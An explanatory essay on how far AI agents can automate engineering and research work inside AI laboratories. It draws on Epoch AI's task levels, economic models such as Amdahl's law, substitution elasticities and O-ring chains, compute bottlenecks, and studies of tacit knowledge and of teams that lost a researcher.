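# Can AI Replace the People Who Build AI? The Automation of Engineering and Research Work in AI Laboratories

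## The work of an AI laboratory and what replacing someone means

An AI laboratory is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies also use their models to do their own work. According to *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the company's staff at first asked chatbots for snippets of code and copied them into their text editors. They now give work to agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. How much of the work AI can take over matters for more than jobs at these companies, because many experts expect AI progress to speed up enormously once AI can do all the work of improving AI.

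A laboratory sells access to its models, so part of its staff does the same work as people at any software company. Customer support helps users who cannot log in or who dispute a charge. Operations staff handle purchasing, recruitment, contracts and offices. The finance team pays invoices, closes the books each month and calculates how much computing power the company can afford. Engineers and researchers make the models, and many people do some of both jobs. Anthropic describes engineering as writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, and research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next.

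### Which work goes first

Many people expect AI to take over this work in roughly the order just given, with support first and research last. They reason that support work is more repetitive, has clearer instructions and is easier to check. A model can learn from ten thousand resolved requests to reset a password. The rule that every invoice above a certain sum needs a second signature is already written down, but nobody has written the rule for finding out why a new model is worse at chemistry than the old one. An accountant can quickly see whether a bank reconciliation balances, while a laboratory may need a year to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

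Engineers seldom write the same program twice and their instructions are often vague, which suggests that programming should be automated late. But because a computer can run code, an automated test can check within minutes, using almost no human time, whether a change does what the test requires. A laboratory can also use the same tests to train a model over a huge number of attempts. If quick, automatic checking matters more than repetition, programming could be automated before both support and finance.

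The automation of science offers some support for this. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that automation has advanced faster in the computational and formal sciences, where a machine can read and replay the outputs and checking them is relatively easy, than in laboratory biology, medicine or the social sciences. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen interviewed AI researchers who expected a similar pattern in their own work. They thought engineering was easier to automate than generating ideas, and predicted that near-term automation would concentrate on coding.

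Tests only cover what someone thought to test, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed without help on 25% of tasks that involve writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's estimate is unverified, but it is low for work that is entirely code. This software has to stay fast and stable under heavy traffic, which may be harder to check with a quick test than whether an answer is correct.

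AI may also improve at many kinds of work at once, rather than automating them one after another. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) contrast "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a small set of tasks, with "rising tides", in which it improves more gradually across many. In their study, workers in the relevant jobs provided more than 17,000 evaluations of AI on over 3,000 text-based tasks from across the US economy. The preliminary results show little evidence of crashing waves. If AI improves at nearly everything together, the order in which work is automated depends heavily on the standard each kind of work must meet. A company might accept customer support replies that are right nine times in ten if a person handles the complaints, but it could not accept financial accounts of that quality.

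So the order is a hypothesis that evidence could overturn. It would count against the hypothesis if a laboratory had handed over most of its programming to agents while people still answered support requests. It would count more heavily against it if agents had begun choosing research projects before they could close the books.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Departments are too coarse a unit for testing any of this, because a researcher's week includes drawing charts and a support team occasionally gets a case that nobody has seen before. The most useful finer-grained list of tasks is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published in June 2026. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks, and economists use it to estimate which jobs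 AI might affect. The O\*NET entry closest to a laboratory researcher's job begins with analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an engineer does.

Epoch AI's version splits AI research and development into over sixty tasks, grouped in six phases. Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the phases as decide (which direction to pursue), design (an approach), build (the code and datasets), run (the experiment), analyse (the results) and communicate (with colleagues). Each phase has its own inputs and outputs. The run phase, for instance, might take in a finished benchmark with its supporting software and produce a set of results. Epoch AI split a task when it thought AI would plausibly take over two parts of it at very different times. It also divided the work more finely wherever taste was needed,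 such as in choosing whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage such choices.

Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Monitoring a training run shows how the levels differ. A training run is a long computation in which many chips adjust a model's internal numbers to fit its data. Whoever monitors it has to spot problems early and correct them. Suppose the loss, a measure of the model's error that should gradually fall, jumps at three in the morning.

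| Level | What AI contributes | The night of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An alarm wakes the engineer, who reads the logs, finds the fault and restarts the run from the last saved copy. |
| 1 | An occasional convenience | She asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means, and otherwise works as before. |
| 2 | A real speed-up on parts of the task | AI summarises the logs and drafts a script to compare machines. She steers throughout and checks everything. |
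| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | She tells an agent to inspect the latest batch of data, then to test a group of chips. She decides which explanation is right and puts the repair together. |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | She has asked an agent to keep the run healthy. It finds the fault and prepares the restart, and she corrects or approves the plan. |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | The agent repairs the run while she sleeps. |

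The step from level 3 to level 4 changes her job the most, because the agent takes over choosing what to look at next while she supervises.

The ratings in the list are the authors' estimates. They drew up the tasks from published literature and brainstorming, and they call the scoring "quite subjective". Epoch AI notes that the essay gives the authors' views and not necessarily those of the organisation. Anthropic has still applied the scale to its internal records, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, the company's model, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, which means level 4. OpenAI sorts its agents' work with the same list of tasks but publishes success rates instead of levels. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 35% in launching them.

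A success rate and an automation level are different quantities. An agent that handles four faults in five may still have an engineer directing every step if the fifth fault could ruin a run that costs millions of dollars. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on a model for mathematics and search, includes ratings by the project's core contributors on their own scale of 1 to 5, where a 4 need not equal a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The ratings reach 4 for experimentation and deployment, but for the design of model architectures and learning algorithms they sit at 2 and never pass 3. This notable gap between running things and designing them fits with OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' activity by phase. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports growing use across the stages of research between January and August, with high-level planning still rare.

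*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the list covers decisions such as which experiment to run next or what to ship in the main model, but omits safety-critical ones such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. Epoch AI itself raises a deeper problem, which is that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. An AI that can pass on its findings in some other way doesn't need to write a memo, for example, so a task could disappear from the work without AI ever having learned to do it.

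Reaching level 5 on one task is also a long way from reaching it on all of them. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their own successors, in the extreme case with little or no human involvement. For example, a model might choose a new training method, use it to train the next model, and then give that model the same assignment. Anthropic says it has not reached this point and that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any of the research and development it has measured. Help Net Security describes OpenAI's goal more loosely, as AI that helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. Arguably, that has already started. Claims that recursive self-improvement is near or already here depend a good deal on how much human help the speaker allows.

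### A task, a job, a person

"AI can replace AI researchers" can mean three things: that AI can do a task researchers do, that a laboratory no longer needs to employ anyone in the job, or that AI can stand in for a particular person so that her team does as well without her. People usually don't notice when they move from the task to the job or from the job to the person, but evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others.

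Troubleshooting at OpenAI is a small example of a task moving from people to AI agents. Researchers there used to ask colleagues for help on an internal channel. Traffic on the channel has fallen as agents take over much of the debugging, and one team has closed its human-staffed support sessions, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The article doesn't mention any job losses as a result, and the people who ran the sessions presumably had other work.

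Whether AI eliminates a job depends on substitution, which is AI doing work that the company would otherwise have employed a person to do. Laboratories more often quote uplift, which is a person's output with AI divided by what the same person would have produced without it. An engineer who fixes eight bugs in a week with an agent, and would have fixed four alone, has an uplift of two. Uplift alone doesn't show whether jobs will be lost, because a team with an uplift of two can do the same work with half its people or twice the work with all of them.

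Uplift is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what the same staff would have produced without AI. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview, one of its models, with what they would have produced without AI. It limited the question to projects they would have worked on anyway, because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic suspects the true figure is somewhat lower. Even an accurate figure for individuals would not show how much faster the laboratory as a whole progresses, and how to convert one into the other is unsettled. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses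 that progress would double if staff simply worked about five times as fast.

Anthropic's account of how assignments change with seniority helps show which part of a job AI is taking over. A new employee might be told to fix a broken export button. With more experience, the same employee is asked to find out why the network slows down under heavy load and has to design the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

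Fixing the button is execution, which means carrying out a task whose goal someone else has set. An agent is also executing when it speeds up a training program after a person has set the target and the correctness checks. Planning the next quarter takes judgement. In research, judgement means choosing which problems matter, what to try next, which results to trust and when to stop, and many people call it research taste. A researcher uses it when she abandons a promising line of work because she suspects that the measurement overstates its results. The slow network falls between execution and judgement, because the goal is given but the method isn't. Anthropic says that Claude can now often supply the method, but that large gaps remain in its choice of goals. METR, an outside nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reached a compatible view after examining Anthropic's internal data. ETV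 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The ladder leaves out review. Pistillo and colleagues treat it as a separate function, alongside execution and decision-making, that a laboratory can hand over or keep. An engineer who no longer writes code may still have a job checking it. The ladder also ranks assignments rather than jobs, and most people work on several rungs. If agents take over fixing every broken button, a senior engineer loses only an occasional chore, but a junior colleague who did little else may lose the job.

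Replacing a particular person is different from filling her job. When a senior researcher leaves, the laboratory can hire someone else with the same title, but the team may still be worse off for years. She takes with her tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and may be unable to. For example, she might look at a training curve and recognize that the data are bad well before she can explain how she knows. Economists have tried to measure what such people contribute by studying teams that lost one. An AI agent that learns from the laboratory's code, logs and messages will not find this knowledge there, but it may not need it. It can replace her if it reaches equally good decisions another way, such as by running ten experiments that she would have known to skip.

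## What economic theory says about the last human tasks

If agents take over most of a research project and leave only the judgement to people, those people might become more valuable to the laboratory than any staff it has had, or the laboratory might manage well enough without them. Economic models can produce either outcome, depending on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

### Amdahl's law

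The simplest of these models comes from computer design. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, an American computer architect, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to any process in which some steps get faster and others don't:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of which are spent writing code, running experiments and drawing charts. If AI makes that work ten times faster, it takes 9 days. The other 10 days don't change, so the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so speeding up AI's part can never make the whole project more than ten times faster.

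In the 19-day version, the tenth of the work that AI did not speed up takes 53% of the time. It has become the bottleneck, the step that limits the pace once the others have sped up. Doubling the AI's speed again would save 4.5 days, while halving the time people spend on decisions would save 5. Human code review has become this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic.

Under Amdahl's law, if AI can speed up a share p of the work, the maximum overall speed-up is 1/(1 − p), so it depends heavily on the last few percent. The maximum is 10 when p is 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, estimated that fully automating research engineering would make AI research about five times faster. A reader who defended the scenario in a reply to *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects essay critical of it, expected a factor nearer three. Read as maximum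 speed-ups, these figures put engineering at 80% and 67% of the process. The essay implies a lower share, because it describes research as mostly looking through data, building intuitions and starting large runs on a hunch.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed process, but a laboratory can reorganise. Ten people who each spent a tenth of their time on decisions can spend all of it on decisions once agents do the rest. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across the economy, covers both the case where people move freely to the tasks that AI can't yet do and the case where they don't move at all. In a laboratory, the benefit of moving people to decisions probably depends on the decision, because ten people can plan ten separate experiments at once but can't think through a single choice of model architecture ten times as fast.

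The human share can also shrink. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% rise in the level of AI technology cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. If that share falls from 10% to 5%, the maximum speed-up doubles. A calculation that uses today's p is therefore a poor guide to how long people will remain the bottleneck.

### Substitutes and complements

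Amdahl's law also assumes that somebody has to do the human part, but a laboratory may be able to use more AI labour instead. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If human labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI labour, and the laboratory responds by using 2% more AI labour per person, the elasticity is 2. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

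A standard formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, shows how much this matters. With equal weights on human labour H and AI labour A, and an elasticity of σ, it is:

output = (½Hʳ + ½Aʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs start at 1, so output starts at 1. AI labour then rises to 100 while human labour stays at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(½ + ½/100), or about 2. If the elasticity is 2, r is ½ and output is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30. The last column of the table assumes that the laboratory pays for each input according to how much output a little more of it would add.

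| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the AI labour | Output if the human staff then doubles | Output if all the people leave | People's share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0 | 99% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30.3 | 32.6 | 25 | 9% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour could not raise output above 2. This is Amdahl's law again, with half of the work made 100 times faster. The laboratory needs its people, and hiring more of them is almost the only way to speed up. With an elasticity of 2, the laboratory could dismiss everyone and keep most of its output, and raising AI labour from 100 to 121 would make up the difference.

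In both cases, an extra hour of human work adds more than it used to, about four times as much when people and AI are complements and five and a half times as much when they are substitutes, because each person has so much AI labour to work with. A researcher's rising productivity is therefore poor evidence that she is hard to replace. The share of value that goes to people is more informative. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economic models of advanced AI, find that making machines better substitutes for labour typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income.

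### Chains and weak links

These formulas deal with amounts of work, but one bad decision can spoil a great deal of good work. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models this effect. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, production takes several steps, and the value of the product depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together. Ten steps with a quality of 0.95 each give 0.60. If the quality of just one step falls to 0.5, the result drops to 0.32.

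Training a model is similar in this respect. Excellent code and a well-run cluster don't help much if the training data are corrupt.

When AI improves most of the steps, the remaining ones matter more. With nine steps at 0.95, raising the tenth from 0.5 to 0.95 adds 0.28 to the result. If AI makes the nine perfect, the same improvement adds 0.45. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the economist David Autor concluded more generally that when automation makes some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

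Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's model to a worker who has limited time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mechanics. A job has n tasks, and the worker divides h hours among them. The quality of each task is her productivity a times the hours she gives it. If machines take over k tasks at quality θ, she divides all her hours among the others:

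output = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For example, a researcher with a productivity of 1 splits ten hours equally between writing code and planning experiments, so her output is 5 × 5 = 25. An agent then takes over the code, at a quality of 4 compared with her 5. She now spends all ten hours on planning, and output rises to 4 × 10 = 40. Ignoring the agent's cost, handing over the code is worthwhile as long as the agent's quality is above 2.5, half of hers.

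Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Because of it, a worker's income can rise when machines take over part of her job, and adding up the tasks AI can do overstates how many people will lose their jobs. But the mechanism relies on quality rising with the hours spent on a task, which is doubtful for research judgement. If the quality of the researcher's planning cannot rise above 6 however long she thinks, output after the handover is 4 × 6 = 24, slightly less than before.

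The model also predicts sudden changes. Automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next, so a company may adopt several tools at once even when AI improves smoothly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a related result for consecutive steps that AI carries out as a chain. In their model, productivity does not rise in proportion to AI quality. For example, an agent that can write an experiment but can't launch it has to hand the work back to a person. If the agent learns to launch experiments, both the person's task and the handover disappear.

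A company's incentives may make a job end even more suddenly. Imas imagines that automating one task costs $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the company still has to employ her afterwards. If it is her last task, the company saves her whole salary. One commenter on the essay concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly lost their value. This is a reason to be careful with evidence that senior researchers are thriving, because that evidence fits both a future in which their judgement stays scarce and one in which AI is a task or two away from replacing them.

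How many people a company employs also depends on how much more work it wants done. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that when AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans answers that the remaining 10% may grow into a better job, or there may be less work and fewer people doing it. A laboratory's finance team could well shrink, since faster processing doesn't create more invoices. Research is different because a laboratory competing to build the best model has many more ideas than it can test. So even if AI were equally good at both kinds of work, finance could lose jobs sooner than research.

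In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) applies the idea of a chain to the whole economy. He notes that desktop computers now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such steps weak links and thinks growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

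In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to quantify this using US data. They find that, task by task, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because machines improve at it faster than people do. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output in Jones and Tonetti's model is only 4% higher by 2040, and any growth explosion becomes detectable some time after 2100.

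Other economists' models produce much faster growth. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Both sides accept that weak links slow growth, and much of their disagreement is about how long those links last. Jones's long delays may also not apply to a laboratory. An economy includes nursing, farming and construction, whereas most of a laboratory's work happens on computers and may include fewer tasks that AI can't do.

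### Computing power as the other scarce input

Computing power is a weak link that a laboratory can't remove by automating its staff. Both the agents and the experiments they design need chips. An agent that replaces a senior researcher by running ten experiments she would have skipped needs computing power for all ten.

It is unclear whether better thinking can make up for fewer chips. A team might learn as much from a small, clever experiment as from a large one. Or it might have to test every promising idea at close to full scale, and extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to settle this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one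 company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If laboratories responded by using far more of it per employee, that would suggest the two are substitutes.

The first version of their model counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so computing power and labour look like strong substitutes. The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

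The second version seems closer to how laboratories work, since methods that help a small model don't always help a large one. But its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of possible large experiments never changed, although the second version is about that number. The 2024 ratio is also disputed, as a later Epoch AI estimate puts 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year in experiments and only 10% in final training runs. The first version is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way, the estimate fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

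A shortage of chips would slow a laboratory down but would not necessarily protect its staff. Suppose that in the CES example computing power is the input that stays at 1, while all labour, human and AI together, grows a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output still only doubles, but now 99% of the value goes to the chips, and people share the remaining 1% with a vast number of agents. The exception would be someone who saves computing power, such as a researcher who knows which experiments to skip. Her judgement becomes more valuable as chips get scarcer, unless an agent can learn to skip the same experiments.

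Interconnects argued in 2025 that laboratories were too short of computing power to let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of it freely. OpenAI has since reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. The starting share is unknown, but the company evidently thinks agents are worth much more of its computing power than before.

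### Does the loop speed itself up?

If AI improves research and research improves AI, progress might accelerate even with no extra people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration and work out when it would happen. Their central measure is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. In the version they calibrate, acceleration requires that:

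return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If their product is below 1, each improvement in AI gives research a boost that gradually fades.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

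There is almost no direct evidence on that figure, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff now produce four times as much with AI, as they reported in the company's survey, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. A 15% rise per point would have increased it about ninefold. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

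The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which 9% would pass. Other corrections make the threshold harder to pass. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and people's output is only one part of research effort. The threshold is also higher if research inputs have grown faster than threefold now that agents use so many chips. The calculation also treats better algorithms as a full replacement for more training computing power, but some evidence suggests that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large models. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists involved call the calibration "very loose" and say that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming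 and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress could also come in spurts. AI may greatly improve the parts of training where results are easy to check, such as the low-level code that runs on chips, but do little for the design of model architectures. If that low-level code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. After that, the pace of progress depends on the parts AI hasn't helped with, as in Amdahl's law.

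Whether AI can replace a laboratory's staff is a slightly different question from whether it can speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at equal cost. A laboratory could reach that point and dismiss its researchers, yet progress no faster because it lacked chips. It could also speed up while people still made the important decisions, provided they didn't hold up the rest of the work.

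### What theory needs from measurement

The economic models don't give a value for p, and counting tasks is a poor way to estimate it because Amdahl's law depends on time. If agents can do 60 of the 66 tasks on a list, but the other six take up half of a project's time, p is 0.5 and the project can go at most twice as fast. The hours used to estimate p have to reflect how the laboratory worked before agents led people to take on extra projects. Even a good estimate can go out of date when the next AI model is released.

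We also can't tell from theory whether people and AI are substitutes, and the answer could differ from one decision to the next. An agent may be able to replace a researcher's choice of learning rate by trying twenty values on a small model, but it can't try twenty research programmes for a year each. Some researchers argue that progress needs little judgement. If they are right, computing power and persistence could replace most of the judgement that researchers now provide.

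Experiments could help. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or using AI labour instead of human labour to make the test cheaper. Asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still. The most direct test of a particular person's judgement would be to take her off a project and see how the others manage. Laboratories are unlikely to do that deliberately with their best researchers, but deaths and sudden departures have created the same test in many other teams.

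## What happens when a team loses a researcher

Sociologists have studied how scientists learn skills from one another, and economists have measured what happened to colleagues of researchers who suddenly died or lost their posts. Hardly any of this work concerns AI, but it shows how hard researchers were to replace when only another person could replace them.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

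Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in the 1960s that we know more than we can tell. He noted, for example, that we can pick out a face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Software now recognises faces very well because it learned from huge numbers of labelled photographs instead of from rules, which nobody could write. A machine can therefore acquire a skill that no person can explain, if it has enough examples and somebody knows the right answers. A senior researcher's biggest decisions supply very few examples. She might choose a new research direction twice a year, and nobody finds out how the directions she rejected would have gone.

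Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realize that anyone needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the sense of balance that keeps a cyclist upright. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part in that community. Cycling through a busy city requires it, because a cyclist has to know what the local drivers expect.

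The staff of an AI laboratory work at keyboards, so they have little use for somatic knowledge. An agent could easily learn why a team gave up on some training method two years ago, because one person could tell it. It may be harder for the agent to learn how strong a result must be before the team believes it. In a review of Collins's 2010 book on the subject, Taber (2013) reports that Collins thinks collective knowledge lets people, unlike machines, act in ways that depend on reading a social situation. Language models have since picked up a good deal of social context from text alone, so the claim looks weaker now.

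### Copying a laser

Collins's interest in the subject began with a new gas laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces its spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that announced it in 1970 to British physicists who wanted their own. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser had the advantage of working at ordinary air pressure. It wasn't especially difficult to make. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

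In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two in government and five in universities, that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Several groups had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, and nobody he spoke to had succeeded. The laboratories that learned to build one did so by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had one, or by exchanging staff with it. Collins traced twelve such transfers, four of which involved somebody moving for a long period. Scientists also described two attempts to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

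The missing knowledge was often mundane. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins explained that a physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Even the experts didn't fully understand the laser, so personal contact could mislead people too. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly into shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

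Some of what the articles left out was secret. The universities were competing, and their scientists tended to answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything more. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth. This makes it hard to know how much a more open article could have taught. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) later examined measurements of sapphire crystals that physicists had spent years trying to repeat. It suggested that adding a little more information to experimental reports could help others reproduce the results.

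An agent inside an AI laboratory starts with much more than a journal article. When it copies a colleague's training code, it copies the apparatus itself, including the equivalent of where the capacitor goes. It can't learn from the code why the capacitor is there or which other positions the team tried, but it may be able to find out by experiment. Collins accepts that somebody could reinvent the laser without reading about it, and two laboratories, one British and one French, were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. Unwritten knowledge protects a researcher's job less well when her replacement has the resources to make all the mistakes she learned from.

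### Weapons designers who stopped testing

If a skill passes only from person to person, it can disappear when those people leave. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this could happen even to the skill of designing nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, a country that wanted to resume would have to partly reinvent the technology.

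*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The weapons designers had detailed computer simulations but said they also needed judgement to know which parts of the simulations to trust. A newcomer with a suitable background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had roughly fifty good designers. One of them tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't.

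The United States paused nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Towards the end of the pause, some senior staff left the weapons laboratories, and those who remained relied increasingly on their computer programs. When testing resumed, a test revealed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. The laboratories had lost experienced people while they had no way to discover their mistakes. An AI laboratory can check most of its ideas within days or weeks, so it should notice sooner if it has replaced good judgement with something worse. The risk is greater for decisions whose results take years to appear.

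MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the designers had a reason to emphasise their own judgement, because a permanent ban on testing threatened their occupation. They also point out that several countries developed nuclear weapons with little personal contact with earlier programmes, and that their first tests all seem to have worked. The knowledge could therefore be replaced, but this took years of work, usually by hundreds of people or more.

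Outsiders can also misjudge how much work this takes. In a summary of their research for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner thought bomb design so simple that he advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory. The work eventually took several thousand people, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

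### When a star scientist dies

Interviews can show that knowledge is hard to pass on, but they can't measure how much a team loses when a researcher leaves with it. Comparing teams before and after a departure doesn't work well, because people often leave teams that are already in trouble. Researchers' sudden deaths are more informative, since they have little to do with how the research was going.

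In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57, while still active in research. They followed the scientists' collaborators on the faculties of American medical schools, which gave them 5,267 pairs of scientist and collaborator. They compared each collaborator with a similar one whose eminent colleague hadn't died, matching the two on career stage, earlier output and the history of the collaboration. After the death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5 to 8% relative to the comparison group and didn't recover.

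A fall of 5 to 8% is small for any one collaborator, but across 47 of them it adds up to the work of two to four people, if all were equally productive. The star's own work is lost as well. The estimate depends on how the economists did the study. In a 2007 draft of *Superstar Extinction*, which covered 137 deaths, they put the decline at 8 to 18%.

Azoulay and colleagues also tried to find out what the collaborators had lost. If they had lost the star's practical skills, the closest and most recent collaborators should have suffered most, because their unfinished projects depended on those skills. Their output did fall further, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance. If the star had mainly helped people get grants, collaborators of stars with good connections to the main US funding agency should have lost more, but they didn't. Output fell more steeply for scientists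 who worked on topics close to the star's and for those whose star was more highly cited. The researchers conclude that the collaborators had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

This suggests that scientists could replace a colleague's execution more easily than her judgement about what to try. The evidence is indirect, because the economists inferred the importance of ideas by ruling out other explanations. They also studied established faculty rather than the students and junior researchers in the star's own group, who probably depended on the star much more.

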